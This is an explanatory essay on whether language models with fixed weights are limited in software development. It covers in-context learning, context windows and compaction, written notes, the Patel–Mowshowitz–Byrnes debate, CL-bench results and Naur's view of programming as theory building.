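# In-context learning, fixed weights and the limits of AI software development

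## The argument, and three things "a cap" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Programmers now use these models as coding agents, which read a software project, change its code and run the result. The model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, do not change while the agent works, so anything it learns on a job has to fit in the text it can take in at once or in files it can open later. Some people conclude that this caps what AI can do in software development, especially where hard reasoning must build on months of experience with one project. Others think longer inputs, good notes and stronger models compensate for the fixed weights.

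### How a model gets its weights, and what it works with afterwards

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next word over a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a model fresh from pretraining is not much good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning), on people's judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and, for coding, on large numbers of tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed.

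Then the developers freeze the weights and release the model. Telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. One reason to keep the weights fixed is that hostile users could teach bad behaviour to a model that updated on every conversation. Another is that new training tends to overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

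A deployed model does have a context window, which is the text it can take into account at once, measured in word pieces called tokens. The window has to hold what the model writes as well as what it reads. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. A model can improve at a task within the window without any change to its weights. For example, given three reports in a house style, it will usually get the fourth right. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. The largest windows now hold one or two million tokens, and Transformer estimates that two million is about 25 novels.

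### One agent, one working day

A model alone can only return text. To make an agent of it, a surrounding program, the harness, runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Every request contains the whole conversation so far, so the model's apparent memory over an afternoon comes from a growing transcript that the harness resends each time.

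Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, at nine in the morning and asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a payroll program. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would typically run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each result goes into the context window. By eleven the window holds a good deal of information that isn't in any project file, such as which repair looked right but broke the overtime report. Around this time the developer mentions that the tax module's odd rounding order is deliberate, because an auditor insisted on it.

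After lunch the window is nearly full, and the harness compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter summary. The summary keeps the developer's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The harness then rereads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from disk, along with up to five other files. If the summary left out the remark about the auditor and nobody wrote it down, the agent may well remove the rounding order that afternoon while tidying the code. Codex instead replaces the conversation with a version that includes an encrypted item. By Bolin's account, this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation, which a plain summary would not.

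At six the developer closes the session. The edited code and the transcript remain. The developer can reopen the transcript the next day, but the same context window still limits how much of it the model can take in. Claude Code also writes notes for itself. Anthropic lists four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approaches the user confirmed, project decisions that can't be learned from the code or its history, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. By design, the notes leave out what the agent could work out again from the code, including the architecture and past debugging fixes.

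A new session the next morning begins with a fresh window. It loads CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic advises keeping under 200 lines, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the notes, whichever limit comes first. The agent opens the other notes only if it looks for them. It can rebuild most of yesterday's picture of the program by reading the code again, which takes time and tokens. The dead ends are harder to recover, because finished code seldom records what its author tried and gave up. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares the situation to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. The comparison is a little harsh, since a shift can leave notes, but as Anthropic acknowledges, whoever writes them has to choose what to include before knowing what the next task will be.

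### Patel's essay and Mowshowitz's reply

The best-known statement of the worry is *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools from language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting and co-write essays. These are short tasks with language as both input and output, and Patel rated the models five out of ten at them. Patel's complaint was that an employee who starts at five gets better, while the models stayed at five however much Patel adjusted the instructions.

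Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Patel compared this with learning the saxophone, which a child does by blowing, listening and adjusting. If a teacher instead sent each pupil away at the first mistake and gave written notes on what went wrong to the next pupil, who had never touched the instrument, no set of notes would be good enough. Notes are all that a user can give a model. Patel thought further training would not solve the problem either, because somebody would have to build a practice environment for every small part of the job, whereas Patel's own editors improved by noticing things for themselves.

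Patel granted that models learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few bad paragraphs, the model's next suggestions were good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Compaction did not solve this. Claude Code would often undo an optimization that Patel had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the optimization.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work, and even odds that by 2028 one could do a small business's taxes from start to finish. Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025. The essay is optimistic about the longer run, because once models can learn on the job, all the copies of a model could pool what each has learned.

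People who cite the essay in arguments about programming tend to overlook what it says about software. Patel expected text summaries to be brittle in domains outside software engineering, but saw software as the favourable case because it is "very text-based". The essay's only evidence from programming is the lost optimization. The rest comes from editing and writing, where much of the skill is taste.

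The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, and attributed much of the complaint to "Skill Issue". If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, then Patel can save such examples and load them at the start of every session. A programmer who wants an optimization preserved can explain it in a comment in the code, as people do for one another, though Mowshowitz did not know whether this already worked. The saxophone story leaves out that the teacher can write notes of hundreds of thousands of tokens, give the pupil access to far more, provide new tools, and send in the same pupil in the same state as often as necessary. Mowshowitz said that with enough work he would write a program to make a robot play the instrument. He added that employees are expensive to train too, and that few firms had yet put comparable effort into an AI.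 Mowshowitz agreed that nobody had solved continual learning, meaning improvement through a sequence of experiences after deployment, but was inclined to take the other side of both bets.

The advice about comments seems right for the loss Patel described and for most losses that somebody notices. It helps less with the many small things Patel's editors picked up without being told, because someone has to notice a thing before writing it down. The robot saxophonist example is about engineering a substitute for a skill rather than learning it. That is hardly a serious answer in music, but it is a fair one in software, where a script that does the job is often exactly what the customer wanted.

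Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comment Mowshowitz reproduces, raised a different objection. He thought that for most useful tasks, something other than AI's inability to learn on the job was holding it back. Software agents in mid-2025 could not match people given three hours, usually because the agents were confused or not clever enough. Agents that failed at three-hour tasks were not yet good enough for six months of experience to matter.

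Patel returned to the subject in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He considered the opposing view that if an employee takes six months to become productive, a large enough context window could perhaps hold those six months. He answered that the memory a model needs for its context grows with every token, and that whatever a model learns in one session is lost to all the others unless it gets back into the weights. The question was still open among researchers that autumn. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thought a 2036 without superintelligence unlikely, but named unsolved continual learning, together with a failure of models to generalise, as the most likely technical reason for it.

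### The argument in four steps

Applied to software, the worry comes to this:

1. The weights of a deployed model do not change in use.
2. Context and written memory cannot supply what experience supplies.
3. Some software work needs what experience supplies, combined with advanced reasoning.
4. So there is a cap on what AI can do in software development.

The first premise is widely accepted, though it has exceptions, including one in programming. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor updates from its users' behaviour, over more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns only which suggestions people accept, across all users together, and nothing specific to anyone's project.

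Most of the dispute is about the second premise, and much of it depends on what "cannot" means. In the weak sense, notes and long inputs do not currently do for an agent what practice does for a person. Patel's hundred hours are evidence for that. In the strong sense, they never could, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has defended a claim of this stronger kind. Mowshowitz can accept the weak claim as a description of 2025 and still reject the strong one.

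The third premise requires work in which experience with the project and hard reasoning are inseparable. Plenty of project knowledge takes experience to acquire but little reasoning to use, and can be written down. For example, a line in CLAUDE.md can record that the build server needs a restart on Mondays. There are also many hard reasoning tasks, such as devising a faster sorting routine, that need no history with the project. The computer scientist Peter Naur gave a reason to think that some work does require both. He argued in 1985 that the core of programming is a theory of the program in the programmers' heads, which documents do not fully convey.

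The conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest premise. If notes do not yet match experience, and some work goes better with experience, then agents will do that work less well than they could, but most people would not call that a cap.

### Three senses of "cap"

In the strictest sense, a cap is a ceiling in principle, meaning a task that no fixed-weight system could do, whatever its context, time and budget. Suppose a developer who has looked after one database engine for five years reads a proposed change to the way it locks records, sees that it will jam under load, and devises a scheme that will not. If that ability could exist only as altered connections in a brain or a network, and no description, rereading or experiment could replace it, a fixed-weight system could never do the job. The dispute is over whether any real task is like this. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement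 learning, and Khurram Javed offer a general reason to expect that some are. Their "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises, holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations. But an agent that rereads its notes every morning is also updating something, so the hypothesis implies a ceiling only when combined with the strong reading of premise 2.

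A practical ceiling is a task that fixed-weight systems cannot do at the context lengths and costs available now. For example, a bank may want to redesign a twenty-year-old settlement system. The reasons for the present design are spread over thousands of incident reports, code reviews and emails, and the redesign depends on how those reasons relate to one another. No model on sale can take in all of that material, though one that could might manage the redesign. *Long-running Agents*, a post on the engineer Addy Osmani's site, argues more generally that even a million-token window fills, that performance declines well before it does, and that a 24-hour run will not fit into any window now planned.

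In the mildest sense, a cap means that the agent does a task worse or more slowly than a developer who has spent months on the same project. For example, a nightly test might fail because the clock on a test server drifts. The experienced developer recognises the cause and fixes it in ten minutes, while the agent needs two hours of reading and rerunning to arrive at the same fix. The agent can still do the task, though the extra time may matter a good deal to whoever pays for it.

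Evidence for one kind of cap is often poor evidence for another. Patel's lost optimization shows a shortfall in the tools of 2025, and a single code comment might have prevented the loss. Patel later calculates how much memory context requires. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token in the window takes up 320 kilobytes of memory, while each token of training text accounts for 0.075 bits in the weights, a 35-million-fold difference according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. A million tokens of project history would therefore need 320 gigabytes for a single session. This is a reasonable argument for a practical ceiling, but not for a ceiling in principle. Patel adds that researchers already have several working ideas for storing context more compactly.

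Practical limits also change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled, so engineers built resets into the harness. It gives the need for these resets as an example of an assumption that can become outdated when a better model arrives.

One agent completing a task proves that no ceiling exists for that task, though the agent may have taken ten times as long as someone who knows the code. A thousand failures, however, show only where the practical ceiling was for those models on those budgets. Establishing a ceiling in principle would take an argument about what fixed weights can compute, and that argument might apply only to tasks that no software team ever meets.

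The shortfall looks like the easiest of the three to measure, and Greenblatt's objection matters most here. When an agent does worse than a developer with six months on the project, the cause may be the missing six months or weaker reasoning, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. A better test is to run the same system twice on the same tasks, once with access to its earlier experience (a stateful run) and once without (a stateless run). The difference in performance measures how much the experience helped that system, in the form in which it could use it.

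## What a model can learn from its context window

The argument's second premise is that context cannot supply what experience supplies. This is partly a claim about what a network with fixed weights can do with the text in its context window. The theory is fairly exact for small cases. For large ones, there is a dispute about principle, some arithmetic about capacity and, since early 2026, a benchmark that comes close to testing the claim.

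### How earlier text changes later output

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks built around a mechanism called attention. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. When it processes a new token, it scores each earlier token by multiplying the new token's query with the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and uses the result to update its representation of the new token. A transformer repeats this in dozens of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input.

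The fixed weights determine how the network computes queries, keys and values. These are activations, meaning temporary numbers that depend on the text. When the developer in the payroll example remarks that the rounding order is deliberate, the network can use the remark's keys and values to process any later token, such as one about the tax module, until the remark leaves the context window.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that attention can do something recognisable as learning. They studied linear attention, a simplified form that multiplies the values by the raw scores, whereas ordinary attention first rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. They proved that one layer of linear attention can perform one step of gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training.

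A small case shows how. The context holds two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to give the output for x = 3. Gradient descent would fit a rule y = w·x, starting from w = 0. At each step it takes the error on each example, multiplies it by that example's x, adds these up, and moves w by the total times a step size, here 0.1:

new w = w + 0.1 × [(2 − w·1)·1 + (4 − w·2)·2]

With w = 0 the bracket is 2 + 8 = 10, so w becomes 1.0 and the prediction for x = 3 is 3.0. The attention layer computes the same prediction without storing w. Its query is 3, its keys are 1 and 2, and its values are 2 and 4. The scores are 3·1 = 3 and 3·2 = 6, and the weighted sum is 3·2 + 6·4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.1, a factor built into the layer's weights, gives 3.0.

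A second layer can take the second step if the first has also replaced each example's value with the part still unexplained, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for the first example and 4 − 2 = 2 for the second. The new sum is 3·1 + 6·2 = 15, and adding a tenth of it raises the prediction by 1.5 to 4.5. The true answer, if the rule is doubling, is 6. Each further layer halves the remaining error, so ten layers would bring the prediction within 0.01 of 6.

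The same example shows what stays fixed. The number of steps in one pass through the network cannot exceed the number of layers, and training sets the step size. A step size of 0.2 would have reached 6 in one step, but on the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) it would make w alternate between 0 and 4 forever. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on simple regression problems and found that they behaved much as the construction predicts. This shows that fixed weights can hold a learning procedure as well as facts, but not that a large model reading a codebase runs gradient descent.

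In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed interpreting in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this view, pretraining gives the model hypotheses about what kind of text it is reading, each with a prior probability, and the context shifts those probabilities. Suppose a model gives 60% to "double the number", 30% to "add one" and 10% to "raise two to that power". The example (1, 2) fits all three, so the probabilities stay the same. The example (2, 4) rules out adding one, which leaves doubling at 86% and powers of two at 14%. For x = 3, the model then answers 6 but gives 8 some probability. A third example, (3, 7), would rule out both remaining rules. All three examples fit another rule, the largest number of pieces that x straight cuts can make of a pizza. But a model that didn't start with that rule could never learn it by reweighting its hypotheses, however many examples it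 saw.

### Byrnes's case against relying on context

Steven Byrnes thinks a model cannot gain real expertise from its context window. He distinguishes information, which lets a system keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which gives it new ways to think about things. His main examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, and a person who has spent twenty years in a career. Both start as beginners, build each new skill on the last, and work out things that nobody showed them. He thinks no set of notes would make a 15-year-old the equal of a 35-year-old expert, and no context window would turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5.

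Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and has suggested that longer contexts might be enough for continual learning. Byrnes imagines sealing a country of real geniuses in a datacenter for a hundred years, and says they would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. To judge whether copies of a model with fixed weights could do the same, Byrnes then imagines putting a huge textbook of an unknown science, wildly different from anything in the training data, into a model's context. Byrnes is certain that the model could not understand the field, criticise it and extend it, and argues that a model that cannot do this with the finished textbook has little chance of writing one.

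Byrnes bases this certainty on an argument about imitation. His example is a program like DeepMind's deep Q-network of 2013, which learned Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights as it went. Someone records its play from the first random moves through a million updates, trains a transformer to predict each next move, and then freezes the transformer. An ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would discover the learning program and could continue improving where the recording stops. A real transformer can only learn the forward pass (one run from input to output) that comes closest to matching the recorded play. It would then have to reproduce with activations alone what the original did by changing its weights a million times. Byrnes says a language model can likewise imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of category theory, but not the process that changed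 Joe, or at least not well enough to carry on through years of building a new field.

Byrnes accepts von Oswald's result and thinks it supports his argument, because a forward pass can hold only a few steps of learning. Language models might manage the first minute of the sealed-country scenario. Byrnes also says he is not claiming that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence.

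The imitation argument is good against a model that has only learned to predict text. It is weaker against current coding models, because developers also train them by reward on tasks, and reward can favour a model that learns well from its context. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues ran an experiment close to the thought experiment. They trained a transformer on recorded learning histories of game-playing agents, and the frozen transformer then improved at new tasks from its context alone. The environments were small, such as a dark room where the agent had to find a goal, and Byrnes hesitates to take the result at face value.

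Byrnes also says the argument still holds if the model runs 10,000 forward passes and writes out its reasoning between them. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the model can read in each pass what it wrote in earlier ones, and its computation therefore no longer stops at the top layer.

### What the replies establish

One reader asked Byrnes whether in-context learning fails to approximate Bayesian learning, approximates it badly, or approximates it well until some capacity runs out. Byrnes had no view on the first two and answered that the true hypothesis lies far outside the model's hypothesis space, however large the context is. In the small example, this means the pizza rule is missing. This answer makes the claim clear but also empirical, because nobody has a list of what a large model's stock contains. If the model can combine familiar pieces in new ways, its stock may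 cover much more than a list of finished rules would.

Another reader proposed an agent with a database. If a user tells it their favourite colour, it records the colour and looks it up from then on. Such a system could in principle store the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, and the reader saw no reason not to call this learning. Byrnes did not mind what people called it but said it was not the kind of learning at issue. The disagreement is partly about the word "learning". For software, the important question is whether a model can use the textbooks once it has looked them up, which is also the question in the textbook experiment.

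A more interesting reply was that if a learning system could reach true understanding, its developers could freeze it at that moment, and the frozen copy would understand too. Being frozen therefore cannot by itself prevent understanding, and the remaining question is whether present models have it at all. This seems right as far as it goes, since a developer who stopped forming new memories would still know the database engine they had already learned. But a frozen copy has only what the system learned before it was frozen, and no company trains a model on the history of one private payroll program. The reply removes an objection to expertise in fixed weights but leaves open how a model gains expertise in a particular project.

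### Universal computers, and programs nobody has

Strong versions of the second premise have a mathematical problem. A model that reads a bounded amount of text and stores nothing is a finite machine, and there are computations that no finite machine can perform. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an external memory removes this limit. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a memory it could read and write. Without changing the weights, he prompted the model to act as a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The machine had only 15 internal states and two symbols, so the model had to answer only a short list of prompts correctly.

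A coding agent with a file system has a memory of this kind. If a computer could compute whatever the experienced developer's brain does, then a fixed-weight agent with unlimited files and time could compute it too, so there would be no cap in the strictest sense, a limit that holds even in principle.

The proof shows that the machine can run any program, but somebody has to supply the program, and nobody has one that turns five years of incident reports into a sense of which locking schemes will jam. The proof doesn't show whether the model could find that program, or how long the computation would take. Training even a small network of a million weights takes at least a million multiplications per update. At ten tokens per multiplication and a hundred tokens a second, a model doing the arithmetic in writing would need about 28 hours for one update, and more than 3,000 years for the million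 updates of Byrnes's Atari player. It would also make mistakes in that much arithmetic.

However, an agent doesn't have to do the arithmetic in writing. It can use its terminal to write a training script, run it on a graphics processor and finish in hours. Byrnes anticipated this reply. The learning would then come from the script, which collects data and updates weights in a loop, and Byrnes treats such systems as a separate question and leaves open whether they work. That is fair in an argument about imitation learning, but setting these systems aside leaves out much of what AI can do in software, because a working program is equally useful to a customer whichever model's weights were updated.

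An agent that trains a tool does not itself gain the knowledge the tool has learned. For example, it could train a small network on a project's history to predict which changes will break the overtime report, and consult it the way a person consults a chess engine. It would get the predictions without the reasons, and could not easily use them to devise a better design. To bring the experience into its own reasoning, the agent would need changed weights. It could train a copy of itself, or use something like test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it is in use.

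### Fifteen million tokens

Amodei has suggested that context might suffice. The commentator Vladimir Nesov calculated that 500 days of work, at 30,000 tokens a day, come to 15 million tokens. He thought that would be more than enough for a model to go from its first day in a job to knowing what it was doing, provided the work was mostly text.

Windows in 2026 hold about a fifteenth of that. *RealCLI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that work through a command line, lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 and for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. At Nesov's rate of 30,000 tokens a day, that window lasts 33 days. Thirty thousand tokens is a little over 20,000 words, roughly what a person might read and write in a day. It is a low rate for an agent, which can use up a million tokens in a single long run as it reads source files and test output. Nesov had in mind a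 daily digest of observations that the model itself chose to keep, which grow into files of several megabytes, so a person or a model still has to select what goes into the digest.

A context of 15 million tokens would need 4.8 terabytes of memory at Llama 3 70B's 320 kilobytes a token, which is within reach of hardware. Nesov pointed out that the machines most models had been running on hold about one terabyte, while a rack of 72 Nvidia chips of the generation then arriving holds 14 and racks planned for 2028 would hold 147. One session would take up about a third of the 14-terabyte rack.

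Cost is the more immediate obstacle. *腾讯混元Hy4 preview首发实测* (2026), a hands-on test of Tencent's Hy4 preview model by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the price as 6 yuan (under one US dollar) per million input tokens, or 0.3 yuan for input that the provider has already processed and cached. An agent's harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so 200 calls with 900,000 tokens in the window would cost about 1,080 yuan for input without the cache and about 59 with it. The cache helps only while the start of the text stays the same, so editing an early passage brings back the full price. Even at the cached rate, 200 calls on a 15-million-token history would cost about 900 yuan per session, not counting the model's output.

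In the same test, the model received 930,000 tokens, made up of Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels and a company's annual report. The tester asked for at least five passages in which one character mentions the "dark forest", and a comparison with the report's investment strategy. The model answered in about nine minutes and located eight passages by chapter. That is respectable, though the novels are famous and the model may know them from training. The task also tests finding information, which is easier than learning from it. When Nesov made the calculation, a reader doubted that any model could make real use of more than a few hundred thousand tokens. Nesov replied that if useful length failed to improve, the first public signs would probably come in 2026.

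*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several of them did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but every model's performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder. A window's advertised length is therefore an upper bound, and how much of it a model can use depends on the task. Nesov's estimate may still prove right, since an employee needs the skills learned from a book more than its words, and reinforcement learning might teach models to use very long inputs. As of late 2026, neither the length of context windows nor models' ability to use them had reached what the estimate requires.

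A participant in the same discussions used chess to illustrate how far in-context learning still has to go. A model can learn the rules from its context, but it cannot learn in context to play like the best humans from the amount of data they use.

### Hunches and handoffs

Timothy B. Lee's argument in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* overlaps with Byrnes's but starts from an observation. Lee gave ChatGPT five paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written and asked who the author was. The model was unsure and suggested two other writers. Given four more paragraphs, it confidently named Lee but could not say what in the text identified him. Lee calls this implicit knowledge and argues that a model acquires nearly all of it in training. People keep acquiring it every day, as hunches and half-formed theories that they cannot yet put into words.

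Lee says context windows have stayed near a million tokens for a couple of years and developers keep well below the maximum, so long jobs depend on handoffs through files. Anthropic compares this to engineers working in shifts. Lee compares it to staffing a job with a different temp every week, where each temp never gets what the previous one could not put into words.

Lee's example from programming partly supports the opposite view. As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee spent weeks reading about the company's systems before writing the few lines that added a column to an internal database. Lee grants that a model can read in seconds what takes a person hours, and that a coding agent would not have needed weeks.

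The handoff argument also has a gap. A hunch that a model forms from its context depends on the text and the weights. The weights don't change between sessions, so if the text survives, a new session can form much the same hunch again. A team that wants to pass on its reviewers' taste can save fifty of their comments instead of a paragraph describing the taste. A handoff permanently destroys a hunch only if it came from more text than the next session can load, or from text that nobody kept. Lee's point is then about capacity, which supports a practical ceiling more readily than a ceiling in principle. Lee's wider forecast, that people would have to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years, also depends on the claim that models cannot build up good hunches from what they read, and the authorship test is not evidence either way on that claim.

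### CL-bench

The closest thing to Byrnes's textbook experiment is CL-bench (CL stands for context learning). Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that was unlikely to be in models' training data. Some of it is invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. The rest comes from altered versions of real specifications and from niche or very recent material, such as manuals for new products. Each context took about 20 hours of expert work and contains everything needed to solve its tasks. There are up to 12 tasks per context and 1,899 in total. Experts also wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no checks per task, which a model uses to grade the answers, and an answer must pass every check to succeed.

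Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, while the newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. Window size had little to do with the low scores, since the contexts average 10,400 tokens, about a hundredth of a large window. Scores did fall as inputs grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Models did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to infer a law from data or work inside a simulated environment instead of applying rules stated in the text. This is a reason to doubt that logs can replace project experience, because logs seldom contain explicit rules.

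One of the tasks resembles ordinary software work. The context documents a programming interface for delivery drones, and a user asks to launch an urgent shipment of hazardous goods in gusting wind by calling force_launch_override(), a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro identified the function as undocumented and refused to use it. However, its alternative code left out the documented call that requests airspace, which is legally required in this invented setting, and never filled in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four checklist items and failed the task.

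Failures like this one suggest that the scores understate how much the models take in. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 satisfied 76% of all checklist items but passed only 22.6% of tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single item, and in three-quarters of these it had broken a local rule about format, order, completeness or an edge case. The rule was nearly always in the context, but usually not in the user's question. Twelve established methods, most of which retrieve relevant passages or have the model check its own work, either raised the score by less than a point or lowered it.

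A simple procedure did help. Zhong and colleagues had the model write out the rules that a valid answer must obey, draft an answer, then check the draft against its list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%. The model's lists covered 94% of the local-rule items on the experts' checklist, which it never saw. So the model could find the rules when told to, but by default it did not look for them. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a similar gain for GPT-5.1, from 21.1% to 25.8%, when a system turned the context into written skills before the model answered.

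Training can also improve how well a model learns from context. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) had a model rewrite 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and internet standards, with changed names and numbers so that questions about them could not be answered from memory. They then generated questions and kept those that a strong model could answer with the document but not without it. Training on about 9,600 of these examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised a small open model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 24.6%. Its scores on coding tests hardly changed, so the gain does not show that it became a better programmer. But the architecture stayed the same, so the gain is evidence that low scores on the benchmark are not a fixed property of transformers.

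*CL-bench Life* (2026), a sequel to CL-bench about everyday life, consists of 405 tasks set in group chats, scattered notes, revision histories, bank statements and exercise logs. Ten models solved 13.8% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.4 did best with 19.3%, compared with 1.7% when it was not given the context. When the models reasoned before answering, longer contexts were not consistently harder, and GPT-5.4 did best on those above 32,000 tokens. Most errors came from misreading the material rather than overlooking it. In one group chat, Gemini 3.1 Pro took Alice, who had set up the channel and written its rules, for the senior figure, but Clara made the final decisions. Software projects keep much of their history in similar conversations, and an agent that misjudges who had the final say may preserve the wrong decision.

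Scores for newer models have risen slowly. These are the figures in per cent, all under the same pass-every-item rule:

| Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models, first release | 17.2 | 13.8 | Dou and colleagues; *CL-bench Life* |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | – | Dou and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 19.3 | *CL-bench Life* |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 17.3 | *Learning to Learn from Context* |
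| Kimi K3 | 27.0 | 20.0 | *Learning to Learn from Context* |
| Hy4 preview | 27.6 | 21.5 | *Learning to Learn from Context* |
| Small Qwen model, before training | 13.7 | 8.4 | *Learning to Learn from Context* |
| The same model, after training | 24.6 | 13.8 | *Learning to Learn from Context* |

The September 2026 comparison covers Chinese models and one small Google model, but not the strongest American ones. Tencent made both Hy4 and the benchmark.

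How much the results support Byrnes depends on how strange the contexts are. A fictional country's law still has statutes, precedents and courts, so a model can assemble it from familiar pieces. It does so to a considerable extent, getting three-quarters of the checklist right. Byrnes's unknown science was supposed to be unlike anything in the training data, and nobody has written a textbook for such a science. Most software projects are much closer to the fictional country, because their business rules are peculiar but their functions, tables and queries are familiar to every model.

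Context can work well when a model lacks information. *TILES* (November 2026) is a benchmark that compares models on business tasks with and without a company's internal material. Where the models could not have known the answer, they scored about 23% unaided, and retrieved context added 64 points. On control tasks that needed no company knowledge, they scored about 96%, and context added nothing significant. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached about 90% overall. The tasks and marking differ too much from CL-bench's to compare the percentages, but the contrast fits Byrnes's distinction between information and knowledge.

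These benchmarks all give the model its material in advance and score its output. None lets it try something, see how it failed, and try again, which is how Patel's saxophone pupil learns and how a developer learns a codebase. ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench do allow this, and they test whether agents improve with practice within one long task.

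## What developers learn on the job, and how much of it the codebase records

The argument's third premise is that some software work needs hard reasoning combined with what developers learn from experience. Peter Naur made the classic case for a similar claim. Whether the premise holds for coding agents depends on what a developer knows after months on a project, how much of that an agent can find in the files, and how much the rest matters.

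### Naur's theory of a program

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are by-products. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone with a theory of this kind can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A developer who has the theory of a payroll program knows which fact about wages or tax each part of the code handles, why it is written that way, and where a new requirement would fit.

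One of Naur's two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers wanted to extend its language slightly and move it to another computer. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the group that had built it. But in several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined the design, instead of using facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. The original group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers then took over the new compiler without that advice. About ten years later, the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

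Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and training, but regularly got stuck on problems that the installers solved easily.

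Naur thought better documents would not have solved this. To change a program well, a developer has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does. People recognise such resemblances much as they recognise faces or tunes, and in Naur's view nobody can state the criteria. A newcomer therefore has to work beside people who already have the theory, as a music pupil works with a teacher. Patel's saxophone story illustrates the same point. Once the last of those people leaves, Naur considers the program dead, even if it still runs. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to write a new program instead.

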